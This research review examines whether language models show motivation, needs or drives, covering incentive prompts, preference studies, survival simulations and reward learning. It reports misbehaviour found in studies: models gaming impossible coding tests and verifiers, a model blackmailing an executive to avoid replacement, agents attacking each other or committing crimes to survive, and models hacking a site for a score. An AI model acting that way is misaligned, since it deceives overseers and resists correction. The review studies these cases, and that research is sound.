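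Prefixes had larger effects on which task a model chose. With no prefix, models picked each task in a pair about half the time. They picked a task 81% of the time on average when a prefix offered $1,000 for it, and 12.5% of the time when a prefix claimed it was too difficult. Offering money rarely improved the work itself.

### Does motivation explain these patterns?

Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation organises the behaviour of language models much as it organises the behaviour of people. The correlation between models' ratings of tasks and their performance is the weaker of their two pieces of evidence. The tasks included 169 that required physical action, 70 that a model should refuse for legal or ethical reasons, and 83 that were repetitive or endless. These groups overlapped, but could together make up almost a quarter of all the tasks. A model that rates counting to a billion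 as unappealing will also fail to do it in 1,000 tokens, however hard it tries. Words such as "capable", "physical" and "illegal" were typical of models' explanations for their lowest ratings.

When a model rates its motivation for a task, it may therefore be partly predicting how well it will perform. Christopher Ackerman, who ran a later study of incentives, suggests the same about models' reports of how much they like a task, in the comments on his post *Do LLMs Have Desires*. Correlating the ratings with performance only among feasible tasks of one kind, such as short stories, would remove much of this problem.

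GPT-4o assigned the effort scores by reading the finished text, including text it had written itself. These scores had a correlation of 0.81 with its quality scores, so they provide little independent evidence of how hard a model worked.

The prefixes are better evidence of causation, because the researchers added them regardless of the task. They show that a sentence can change both a model's rating and its work, but not that the motivation behind the rating changed the work. If it had, prefixes that raised the ratings should usually have raised performance too, but for GPT-4o they usually lowered it.

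Another possibility is that the ratings reproduce what people write about motivation. The researchers asked 162 people to rate 60 of the tasks. Some rated how motivated a typical person would be, and others rated how motivated a typical AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for people and 0.39 with the ratings for AI systems, although those two sets were unrelated to each other. For example, participants expected people to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems not to be, but the models gave the task high ratings, even though a language model can't do that work.

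Knowing about motivation is different from having it. A benchmark of reasoning about human motives might describe a girl who loves drawing and whose school has started paying her for each picture, then ask what she will do when the payments stop. A model that answers "she will probably draw less" has learned about Deci's experiment, or at least about people like the girl, but its answer doesn't show what the model itself would do after a reward ended. To find that out, researchers have to offer the model a reward and observe its work.

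Ratings fall between these two kinds of test because the question is about the model, but the model can answer by predicting what a person would write. Nahum and colleagues suggest that the human pattern came from pretraining on human text, and that later training added what models report about themselves as AI systems. Collecting the same ratings at several stages of training would test this. Nahum and colleagues came closest to Deci's measure when they asked the models how motivated they were to do a similar task again. They asked this only in runs without a prefix, so it is still unknown whether a promised reward lowers a model's later interest.

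### Tips and threats when there is a right answer

Questions with known answers can be scored without a judge. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight additions to the prompt on 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. The additions included offers of a thousand-dollar tip and a trillion-dollar tip, a threat to kick a puppy, and a story about a mother who needed cancer treatment. Five models answered every question 25 times under each condition.

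The additions had no meaningful effect overall. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by close to 10 percentage points, but it had no such effect on the other models. One threat, an email warning that the model would be shut down unless it got every attempt right, made both Gemini models do worse on those questions because they sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

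On single questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, and the researchers found no way to predict which prompt would help with which question. Many of these changes may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by at least 36 points in one or two of every hundred comparisons, and the science questions alone allowed 7,920 comparisons. A single better answer after a threat is even weaker evidence that the threat helped.

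Samancioglu (2025) reported much larger effects. He collected 3,390 responses from versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini in ten subject areas under six kinds of threat, and found improvements of up to 1,336%. That figure is the largest of many comparisons, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. It also can't refer to accuracy on tasks the models already did reasonably well, because a rise of 1,336% multiplies a score by more than 14, which would push any accuracy above 7% past 100%. Threats may greatly change some features of a model's writing without making its answers more correct.

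Promising payment also seems to have little effect on newer models' performance. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. One version of the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another stated that there would be no payment. The models got 68.6% right with the promise and 68.1% without it. When the prompt also told the models that they were human participants in an experiment, they got 68.6% right whether or not it promised payment.

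The models always got the additions right, but solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles and counted the zeros in a table correctly 27% of the time, so easy tasks alone don't explain the result. The effects of payment on individual tasks followed no consistent pattern.

A modest explanation of the result is that an offer of money gives a model no reason to use whatever effort it has in reserve. Belotti and colleagues go too far in arguing that models always work at their maximum because their architecture fixes the computation for each query. The architecture fixes the computation for each token, but a model can write two sentences of reasoning or twenty pages. In the block-stacking experiments, some models took fewer measurements than they could have. Belotti and colleagues also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, so even a model that responded to money could not have worked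 much longer.

The researchers suggest that this lack of response could help economists who run experiments online, who often can't tell whether a participant has handed the work to a chatbot. The economists could offer payment for some tasks and not others, and be suspicious of a group whose results don't change.

### Why telling a model to try harder can work

Perhaps models are indifferent to dollars because dollars are the wrong incentive. To find better ones, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals and adopting different policies. Each model's choices were consistent enough for the researchers to rank the outcomes and predict 94% of its choices in pairs they had held back.

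The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models, which didn't see the promise, judged which entry was better.

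The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The win rate was no higher when the gap between the two outcomes was larger, or when the models could reason before writing an essay. Even when they could save 1,000 human lives, the models did not produce better work than in a competition with nothing at stake.

Models worked harder when simply asked to. Prompts that told the model not to produce a "merely adequate" text and to use the greatest care won 76.8% of comparisons against prompts without this instruction. The gain was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Calling the model "world-class" at the task rather than "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

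The judges could therefore detect better work, and the models could produce it. But it isn't obvious that the models were trying harder in any deeper sense. The request made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. It also led to rarer words and more concrete lists of actions. These are reasonable responses to an instruction about the kind of text the user wants. A preferred outcome contains no such instruction, and it changed the length of the essays by less than one word.

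Results on standard benchmarks support this reading. *Do LLMs Have Desires* reports that a strongly worded prompt of the same sort did not improve scores on tests of science, mathematics or programming. A plea for excellence can clarify whether the user wants an adequate essay or an outstanding one, but it adds no information to a mathematics problem, where the user clearly wants the correct answer.

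Outcomes did matter in one case. When the prize was something that developers train models to avoid supporting, such as research on weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition that named no outcome. These comparisons excluded outright refusals. So the models do take in the consequences a prompt like this describes, at least when training has probably taught them to react to them. That fits learned incentives better than a general desire for preferred outcomes.

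### Where preferences do change behaviour

Other experiments suggest that a model's preferences matter more when it decides whether to help, or for how long, than when it answers a definite question. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed frontier models rank organisations and then advise a user on donations. The models' advice closely followed their rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to advise on organisations they ranked low.

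The researchers then gave the models yes-or-no questions about short texts and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular organisation. Two models did slightly better for organisations they preferred. For one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% with the least preferred organisation to 89.5% with the most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427. Another model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed none. The researchers also tested agents on 53 research tasks and 16 hacking challenges and found no effect of preference, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

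Slama and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful may override its preferences when it does a task for a user. Such training rewards a correct answer no matter who benefits from it. It gives less guidance about which charity to recommend, so the model's preferences can influence that choice more.

A model's preferences may also affect when it gives up. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), the user asked an agent to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient. The transfer tool always returned an error, often with advice to retry, and the researchers counted the attempts before the agent gave up. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all made more attempts for some recipients than for others. In separate conversations, the models also rated how much they would like each recipient to get a donation. These ratings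 correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude, 0.50 for GPT and 0.42 for Gemini.

With only about sixteen recipients, a correlation of 0.42 could easily be due to chance, though the three results together are less likely to be. They may also reflect caution about some recipients rather than enthusiasm for others. The recipients included political parties and campaigns, and GPT-5.5 often refused to send them money. The researchers excluded refusals from the count, but an agent with milder reservations might make a few attempts and then check with the user.

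The same experiment bears on self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they can choose. Claude and Gemini made more attempts when the user let them pick the recipient than for any recipient the user named. With free choice, 68% of Gemini's runs reached the 300-turn limit, after about 149 attempts. For GPT-5.5, free choice ranked only ninth of fifteen conditions by number of attempts. Another possible explanation is that an agent that can choose tries a second recipient after failing with the first, which would add attempts without any extra motivation. Counting only attempts to pay the first recipient would remove this effect.

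A promised reward can even backfire. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave models the role of an auditor who had estimated a figure in a company's accounts. A senior colleague or the client's finance chief then called the estimate too high or too low without offering any new evidence. In some cases, the challenger also offered better career prospects. The models changed their estimates less when they received this offer, and wrote that it threatened their independence.

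This experiment measured how readily a model gives way, not how hard it works, but it illustrates how a promise can affect a model. Professional rules for auditors treat such inducements as a threat, and the models responded to the offer as a good auditor should under those rules. If larger rewards simply had a stronger pull, the offer should have made the models give way more readily.

### Does training on approval suppress creativity?

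The rewards discussed so far were only words in a prompt, whereas the rewards used in training change the model itself. *The Missing Drive*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that training rewards have the kind of side effect that Deci found in people.

The paper starts from Teresa Amabile's theory that creative work requires knowledge of the field, suitable ways of thinking, and intrinsic motivation. It then proposes things that could serve the function of intrinsic motivation in a language model, whether or not the model experiences anything. These include a persona that gives the model a creative purpose, structured methods that keep it working on an idea, and discussion among several models. The paper also argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) acts like external pressure and so suppresses creativity. In RLHF, people compare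 a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes answers of that kind more likely.

Research on people provides some support for the analogy. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) summarises a study by Amabile and colleagues in which creativity correlated positively with intrinsic motivation and negatively with extrinsic motivation. One suggested reason is that people who want a reward try too hard and stick with their first idea. But Amabile's group also thought that a mixture of both might work well, so external rewards need not be harmful.

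The analogy is weaker on timing. A person who hopes for a prize feels the pressure while working, but RLHF ends before the model receives the user's task, and the prompt usually mentions no reward. By then, training has already changed the model's dispositions. The effects also differ. Deci's students did less of the rewarded activity once the payments stopped, whereas reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, even after training ends.

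If RLHF does make models less creative, there is a simpler explanation than a loss of interest in poetry. People who compare two poems may usually prefer the more familiar one. Since training makes whatever they prefer more likely, the model would then write familiar poems more often, and its poems would become less varied.

*The Missing Drive* proposes training objectives that reward creativity as a substitute for intrinsic motivation. This is hard to reconcile with its argument about RLHF, because a score for originality comes from outside the model just as a score for approval does. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier attempts to build curiosity into reinforcement learning. Those methods give agents an incentive to explore, but in theories of creativity, intrinsic motivation means an interest in the task itself, or even a willingness to redefine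 the task to make it more enjoyable. The paper adds that an agent with its own interests might spend its time on things its users have no use for.

Researchers could test the two accounts of RLHF against each other by training two copies of a model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, one rewarded for approval and the other for originality, and then giving both the same creative tasks. If external reward itself is the problem, both copies should become less creative than the original model. If only the copy rewarded for approval does, the raters' preferences are the cause.

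## Do language model agents have anything like needs?

An incentive, such as a promised reward, attracts an agent from outside, while a need comes from a deficit within the agent. Someone who skipped lunch looks for food even if nobody offers any, and loses interest after dinner. If language model agents have anything like needs, some of their activity should likewise rise and fall with a deficit.

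### Hull's formula and its problems

Clark Hull expressed his drive theory as a formula:

$$E = H \times D$$

Here $E$ is the tendency to perform an action, $H$ is the strength of the habit, which grows each time the action leads to a reward, and $D$ is the drive, which grows with deprivation. A well-trained rat with a habit strength of 0.9 and a drive of 2 has a tendency of 1.8 to press a lever. A poorly trained rat with a habit strength of 0.3 and a drive of 6 has the same tendency. If either factor is zero, the tendency is zero, so a rat won't press the lever if it is full or if it is starving but knows nothing about the lever.

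Hull had evidence for multiplying drive by habit strength. In experiments that Stanley Williams and Charles Perin published around 1940, rats earned food by pressing a bar between 5 and 90 times. The experimenters then stopped the food and counted further presses. Rats that had gone 22 hours without food pressed more than rats that had gone 3 hours, and the difference was larger among rats that had earned food more times.

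Hull also held that rewards work by reducing a drive, but several findings counted against this. Animals work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. They don't learn to work for food delivered straight into the bloodstream, even though it meets their need for energy. Crespi's rats changed their speed with the size of the meal, and Hull later added a term for incentive to his theory. Animals also eat and drink before they have any measurable deficit, and monkeys will take a puzzle apart for no reward, apparently out of curiosity.

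### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt the theory to meet several of these objections. They start from variables that the body regulates, such as temperature and blood sugar, each of which has a *set point*, or ideal level. Drive is the distance from the set point, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance. For one variable with level $h$, set point $h^*$ and intake $k$, the simplest version is

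$$r = |h^* - h| - |h^* - (h + k)|$$

Suppose the set point is 10 and the level is 4. A food intake of 3 raises the level to 7, so the distance from the set point falls from 6 to 3 and the reward is 3. If the level is 9, the same intake raises it to 12. The distance grows from 1 to 2, so the food is now a punishment, with a reward of −1.

The full version combines several variables and adds two exponents:

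$$D = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive from a single variable is the square of its distance. An intake of 3 is then worth 36 − 9 = 27 at a level of 4, but only 9 − 0 = 9 at a level of 7, so food is worth more to a hungrier animal. Needs also compete: if the animal at level 7 is also short of water by 6 units, the same food lowers its total drive only from about 37.1 to 36, a reward of 1.1. Keramati and Gutkin link this effect to evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

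The theory also requires that animals value early rewards more than late ones. Without this preference, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that ate at once and one that went hungry until the last minute and then ate would earn the same total. When later rewards count for less, the best policy is to return to the set point quickly and stay there.

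An animal can act before a deficit appears because it learns which events reduce its drive. In one experiment, animals received a warning signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the temperature drop gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

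Keramati and Gutkin propose a similar solution to the puzzle of injected food, in which animals estimate the value of food and water from the taste, long before digestion. Thirsty birds learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it directly to the stomach. Water by either route still made them stop drinking. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also stopped seeking water at the set point, whether all or only half of it came through the mouth.

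A language model agent with something like a drive should show the same pattern, stopping when the deficit is gone and starting again when it returns.

Failing to stop doesn't completely rule out a drive, since people have a hunger drive and still overeat. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus for tasty food. With a bonus of 2, the intake that was worth −1 at level 9 is worth +1, so the animal eats past its set point. It still stops eventually, because the bonus stays fixed while the distance from the set point keeps growing.

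### Can models keep a quantity in balance?

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models almost exactly this problem. At each of 100 steps, the model read a number describing the state of "the agent's body" and chose how much to eat. Random events also changed the number, lowering it by an average of 1 per step. Each unit of food earned one point. If the number was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance. The researchers tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each.

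With a single quantity, both models largely succeeded, eating when the level was low and waiting when it was high. With two independent quantities, they sometimes pushed one far past its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 325, leaving it almost 11,000 units above the target. By then the penalty at each step was more than 300 times what the model earned by eating. It still kept the first quantity close to its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose illustrated the types of failure but gave no overall failure rates, though some runs went well to the end.

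They offer four possible explanations. The model may copy its own recent actions. It may fall back on maximising when it is unsure. Training may have combined several goals by simple addition, which can make it acceptable to neglect one of them. Finally, long repetitive work may shift the model's internal activity, perhaps in a way that resembles boredom or fatigue.

The logs fit copying best. A text predictor continuing a sequence would write 15, 20, 25, 30. In another game, the models divided ten units per step between two stocks they were supposed to keep roughly equal. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with too little of the first stock and sensibly shifted towards it, choosing 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, then 8 and 2, by which point the stocks stood at 149 and 151. It carried on to 9 and 1, then 10 and 0, and ended with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. A drive to balance the stocks would have faded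 as the imbalance disappeared. In a third game, where the models harvested potatoes, GPT-4o mini cycled through 2, 3 and 4 while the supply stood at its maximum. A general urge to maximise would have led it to take more.

Even the successful runs are weak evidence of a need. The prompt told the model to "optimise for the best rewards" and called the number homeostatic, so a model that was only following instructions would also keep it in balance. To distinguish a need from instruction-following, the researchers could show the model the same changing number without rewards or any mention of a body, and check whether the model still tried to correct it.

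### Do agents try to stay alive?

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested agents run by eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without telling them to pursue rewards or to survive. The agents were placed on a 30 by 30 grid, and the prompt explained its rules. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reaching an energy source gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

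When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had enough and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept roaming. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o has a persistent exploration drive, but activity that continues regardless of energy is not evidence of a drive for energy. The GPT-4.1-mini agents behaved more like satisfied animals, but they may also have calculated that moving wasn't worthwhile, since it used twice as much energy as staying and brought little further benefit.

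The best-known result comes from a harsher test, in which two neighbouring agents started with 20 units of energy each in a world without energy sources. Some trials added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked with the game sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
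| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials out of six without the extra sentence and in one out of six with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

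GPT-4o's attacks became rare when the model was told that it was in a game, and Masumori and Ikegami argue that the attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the agents were equally close to death in both versions and only the text differed, so if the effect is real, it favours the prompting explanation. The rest of the prompt also reads like the start of a survival story. It lists the agent's age, parent and descendants, asks for its "thoughts and feelings", and presents killing as a way to get energy. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to the human writing in the models' training data.

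GPT-4o attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away, although both received the same prompt, so the difference must come from the models. The experiment doesn't show how much the energy deficit itself matters. To find out, the researchers could start the same pair with 20 units of energy in some trials and 200 in others, without changing the rules.

In another test, the prompt told the agent to collect a treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the route crossed a poison zone and the prompt warned that the agent would "die soon" if it stepped there, their compliance fell to 33.3%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions.

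Refusing to cross could reflect self-preservation, or it could reflect a desire for the treasure, which an agent can't collect if it dies on the way. The three models that always complied advanced about 7 squares on average in the poison version, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that many of their agents died before reaching the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure might therefore hesitate too. Testing agents with a treasure they could certainly reach before dying would separate the two motives.

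*Emergence World* (2026) describes a larger simulation and argues that most tests of agents resemble exams and miss behaviour that develops over weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that each world had ten agents, more than 40 locations, and laws against theft, destruction of property and deception. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive. Euronews (2026) reported that agents running on Grok 4.1 committed 183 crimes in four days before they all died, and that those running on Gemini 3 Flash committed more than 680 in 15 days. The GPT-5 Mini agents committed only two crimes, but neglected to keep themselves alive and all died within seven days.

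Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the makers attribute the crimes to distinct personalities that the agents had time to develop, though four days is not much time for that. The design could also explain the crimes, because the agents had roles with goals attached and, as IFLScience notes, arson and theft were among the tools they could use to gain energy.

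The GPT-5 Mini world is more relevant to the question of needs than the crimes are. Its ten agents did too little to keep up their energy, and they died when it ran out. This is evidence against a strong survival drive in that model, although the agents may not have understood how to earn energy. Their deaths also aren't ten independent results, because the agents shared a world and could influence one another.

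Researchers also disagree about why agents sometimes keep working after being told to stop. Some interpret this as self-preservation, while others attribute it to instructions that don't make clear whether stopping takes priority over finishing the task.

### Do agents get tired?

Fatigue is a need for rest that builds up with work, makes further effort harder and goes away after a break. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested whether tedious work affects agents' attitudes. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent played "Worker C" in a team of four and summarised a technical document under strict rules.

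Half the agents got clear feedback and quick approval. For the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times, saying only that it still didn't fully meet the rules. Hall and Nguyen also varied the fairness of the pay, the politeness of the manager, and whether the agents heard that poor performers might be shut down and replaced. Agents whose work was repeatedly rejected were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. Some also passed this attitude on when asked to write instructions for future agents. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

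Hall and Nguyen suggest that the models were acting out what people write about bad jobs. The experiment gives little reason to prefer fatigue as an explanation, because it combined repetition with unexplained rejection, which well-rested people also resent. An agent that had to summarise six documents, and whose manager praised each summary, would do as much work without the unfair treatment. A tired worker should also produce worse summaries, which a survey of attitudes can't detect.

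It isn't obvious what rest would mean for these agents either. A model keeps no record between calls, so earlier rounds can affect it only through the text that the harness sends again. A fresh copy of the model given the same transcript would be in the same position as the one that did the work. If rest means removing the effects of earlier work, deleting the transcript would do that completely, unless a note left for the next agent survived.

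### A state that resembles desperation

Complaints about work may be role-play, so evidence from inside the network is more useful. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", without using the word or a direct synonym. They then averaged the model's internal activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. Finally, they removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave them an *emotion vector* for each word, which is a direction in the space of possible activations.

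The researchers could measure how strongly the activations pointed in that direction at any moment. They could also steer the model by adding some of the vector to its activations or subtracting it. The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although only one digit differed.

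The evidence most relevant to drives comes from programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one task, the model had to add up lists of numbers faster than the computer allowed. The "desperate" vector became more active as attempts failed. The model then noticed that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula would give the right total. The vector was highly active while the model considered this shortcut, which would give wrong answers for many other lists. Activity dropped when the shortcut passed the tests, partly returned while the model double-checked its work, and dropped again as it finished.

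Steering with the "desperate" vector changed how often the model cheated across seven such tasks, from about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the vector to about 70% when they strongly increased it. Increasing the "calm" vector had the opposite effect, reducing cheating from about 65% to 10%. A transcript could look entirely composed even when the researchers had increased "desperate", so an observer reading only the text might have missed the cause.

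The researchers also used a scenario in which the model, working as a company's email assistant, learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Moderately increasing "desperate" raised this to 72%, and decreasing it by the same amount lowered the rate to zero. Increasing either "happy" or "sad" also lowered the rate, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network or from negative emotion in general. This is much stronger evidence of causation than the maze study provided, where pushing activations towards a move had no more effect than a random push.

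To count as a drive, the state must come from a deficit, energise behaviour and last until the deficit is gone. Failed tests are a kind of deficit, and in the programming example "desperate" rose with them and fell once they passed. The evidence that the state energises behaviour is less clear, because Sofroniew and colleagues measured how often the model cheated, which is a better measure of what it did than of how hard it worked. In Hull's formula, habit determines the action and drive adds force to it. Counting honest attempts before the model cheated or gave up would show whether "desperate" also adds force.

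The state also doesn't seem to last. A hungry person stays hungry during a conversation about the weather, whereas the emotion vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state with a probe trained on dialogues in which characters hid or didn't mention their feelings. The probe did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded mostly to passages with little emotional content. They found no evidence of a persistent state, though the model may keep the information in a form their method missed.

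The state could still be analogous to a drive. The failed tests remain in the transcript, so the model can look them up and reproduce the state whenever it becomes relevant. Hunger also depends on something outside the brain, since the body's energy stores stay low even when a person isn't thinking about food. If the transcript reliably brings the state back until the tests pass, it functions as a persistent deficit.

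A harder problem is that the "desperate" vector also responds to a user who has just received an eviction notice, or to a character in a story, because the model learned these concepts largely by predicting text about people. A drive should respond to what the agent itself lacks. The researchers could test whether the vector does this by changing the harness's output to report that failed tests had passed. If "desperate" fell and the work stopped, the reported failure would have been controlling both. To find out whether the state matters for the work, they would also have to suppress "desperate" after real failures and see whether the agent made honest attempts less often.

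### Agents with needs by design

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) propose giving an agent explicit needs. They observe that in most conversational agents, any motivation is implicit in prompts or training. Some research systems add memories, plans or descriptions of desires, but Mikeda and Goertzel argue that these systems still lack a persistent state that changes as needs go unmet.

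Their design replaces hunger and thirst with needs suited to conversation, such as competence, less uncertainty, a good relationship with the user, and staying within legitimate bounds. Each need has a target range. The agent should keep it there, and shouldn't "maximize nurturing forever". The pressure to act on need $i$ is its *urge*:

$$u_i = \omega_i \, \phi_i(t_i - n_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the target, $\omega_i$ is the importance of the need, and $\phi_i$ is a function that turns the gap into urgency. Mikeda and Goertzel describe $n_i$ as a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if it is the current level. They suggest an S-shaped function for $\phi_i$, so that small gaps hardly matter and large ones quickly become urgent. With one such curve, a gap of 0.2 produces an urge of 0.05 and a gap of 0.8 produces an urge of 0.95.

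The agent goes through ten stages on each turn. It reads the conversation, estimates its needs and calculates the urges. These set its general style of thinking, such as how much detail to consider and how easily to switch goals. It then assesses the situation and chooses an abstract action, such as asking for clarification, showing empathy or staying silent. The language model puts the chosen action into words. Afterwards the agent checks how the action affected its needs and updates its memory. The broader framework also includes a pull towards self-preservation, balanced by one towards exploration and growth.

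This is a proposal, so it can't show that designed needs make agents behave better. But it does make clear that an ordinary agent lacks a stored quantity that persists between turns and influences the choice of action before the model writes anything. Such a quantity would also let an experimenter satisfy an agent's need without changing the transcript. The experimenter could set the need for a good relationship to "satisfied" mid-conversation and see whether the agent stopped seeking the user's approval. If the design only passed the needs to a language model as text, though, satisfying one would still require changing the prompt.

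## What does reinforcement learning teach a model to pursue?

A coding agent with no need to pass tests may still work hard to pass them because training rewarded it for doing so. The model may have picked up habits that tend to score well, such as checking an edit before submitting it, or it may have learned to work out what its grader (the program or model that scores it) rewards and do that. Both can produce the same behavior while the model expects to be graded, but the behavior may differ when it doesn't.

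### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Suppose the agent from the billing example attempts the date problem 16 times during training. In 8 attempts it persists, running the tests and editing again until they pass or time runs out, and 6 of these succeed. In the other 8 it stops early and submits its first edit, and 2 of these succeed. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average score is 0.5.

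Training compares each attempt with that average. Every success gets a value of +0.5 and every failure gets −0.5. The average value of persisting is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.5 + 2 \times (-0.5)}{8} = +0.25$$

and the average value of stopping early is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + 6 \times (-0.5)}{8} = -0.25$$

Du and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so their version would double all these values.

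Now suppose a training step changes each attempt's probability by 40% of that attempt's value, making successes 20% more likely and failures 20% less likely. The persistent attempts then make up 6 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 8.8 out of 16, so persistence rises from 50% to 55%. Ten such steps would bring it to 89% if both approaches kept their success rates. Real steps are usually much smaller, and the model also gets better at whatever it practises. Since the same model weights handle every task, the habit may spread from date functions to other work.

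The score is used only in this calculation. The model doesn't receive it as input, and the calculation works just as well if nothing in the model represents scores. Alex Turner made this argument in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, concluding that reward shapes how an agent thinks but that the agent won't necessarily pursue reward.

### Scoring well and trying to score well

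A model can also learn behaviour that scores well but nobody wanted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* traces one such case to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check supplies the score. The models had to find general rules, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". After training, they stopped inferring rules and instead listed the right answer for each train, and the checker accepted these lists.

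This is *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. If listing answers passed more often than looking for a rule, the arithmetic above is enough to explain why listing spread, whether or not the models were thinking about the checker. *Reward-seeking*, by contrast, depends on what the model believes about its grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) separates the two with four examples, which fit in a small table.

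| | Behaves as intended | Exploits the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't reason about the score** | Solves a coding task in the ordinary way | A game-playing agent steers its boat in circles to collect points |
| **Reasons about the score** | Avoids faking test results because a grader would probably notice | Fakes test results because that would probably score higher |

The two models that behave as intended would be hard to tell apart in training, but they may act differently when nobody is checking. Meinke argues that reward-seeking also leads to actions that training never rewarded. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get a high score. He reasons that no training task could have rewarded that action, so the models must have been pursuing the score itself. But a broad habit of getting past whatever blocks a task might also have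 led them to hack the site. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking in models from OpenAI and Moonshot. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores the model during training, an evaluator that runs a test, or a monitor that watches the model at work.

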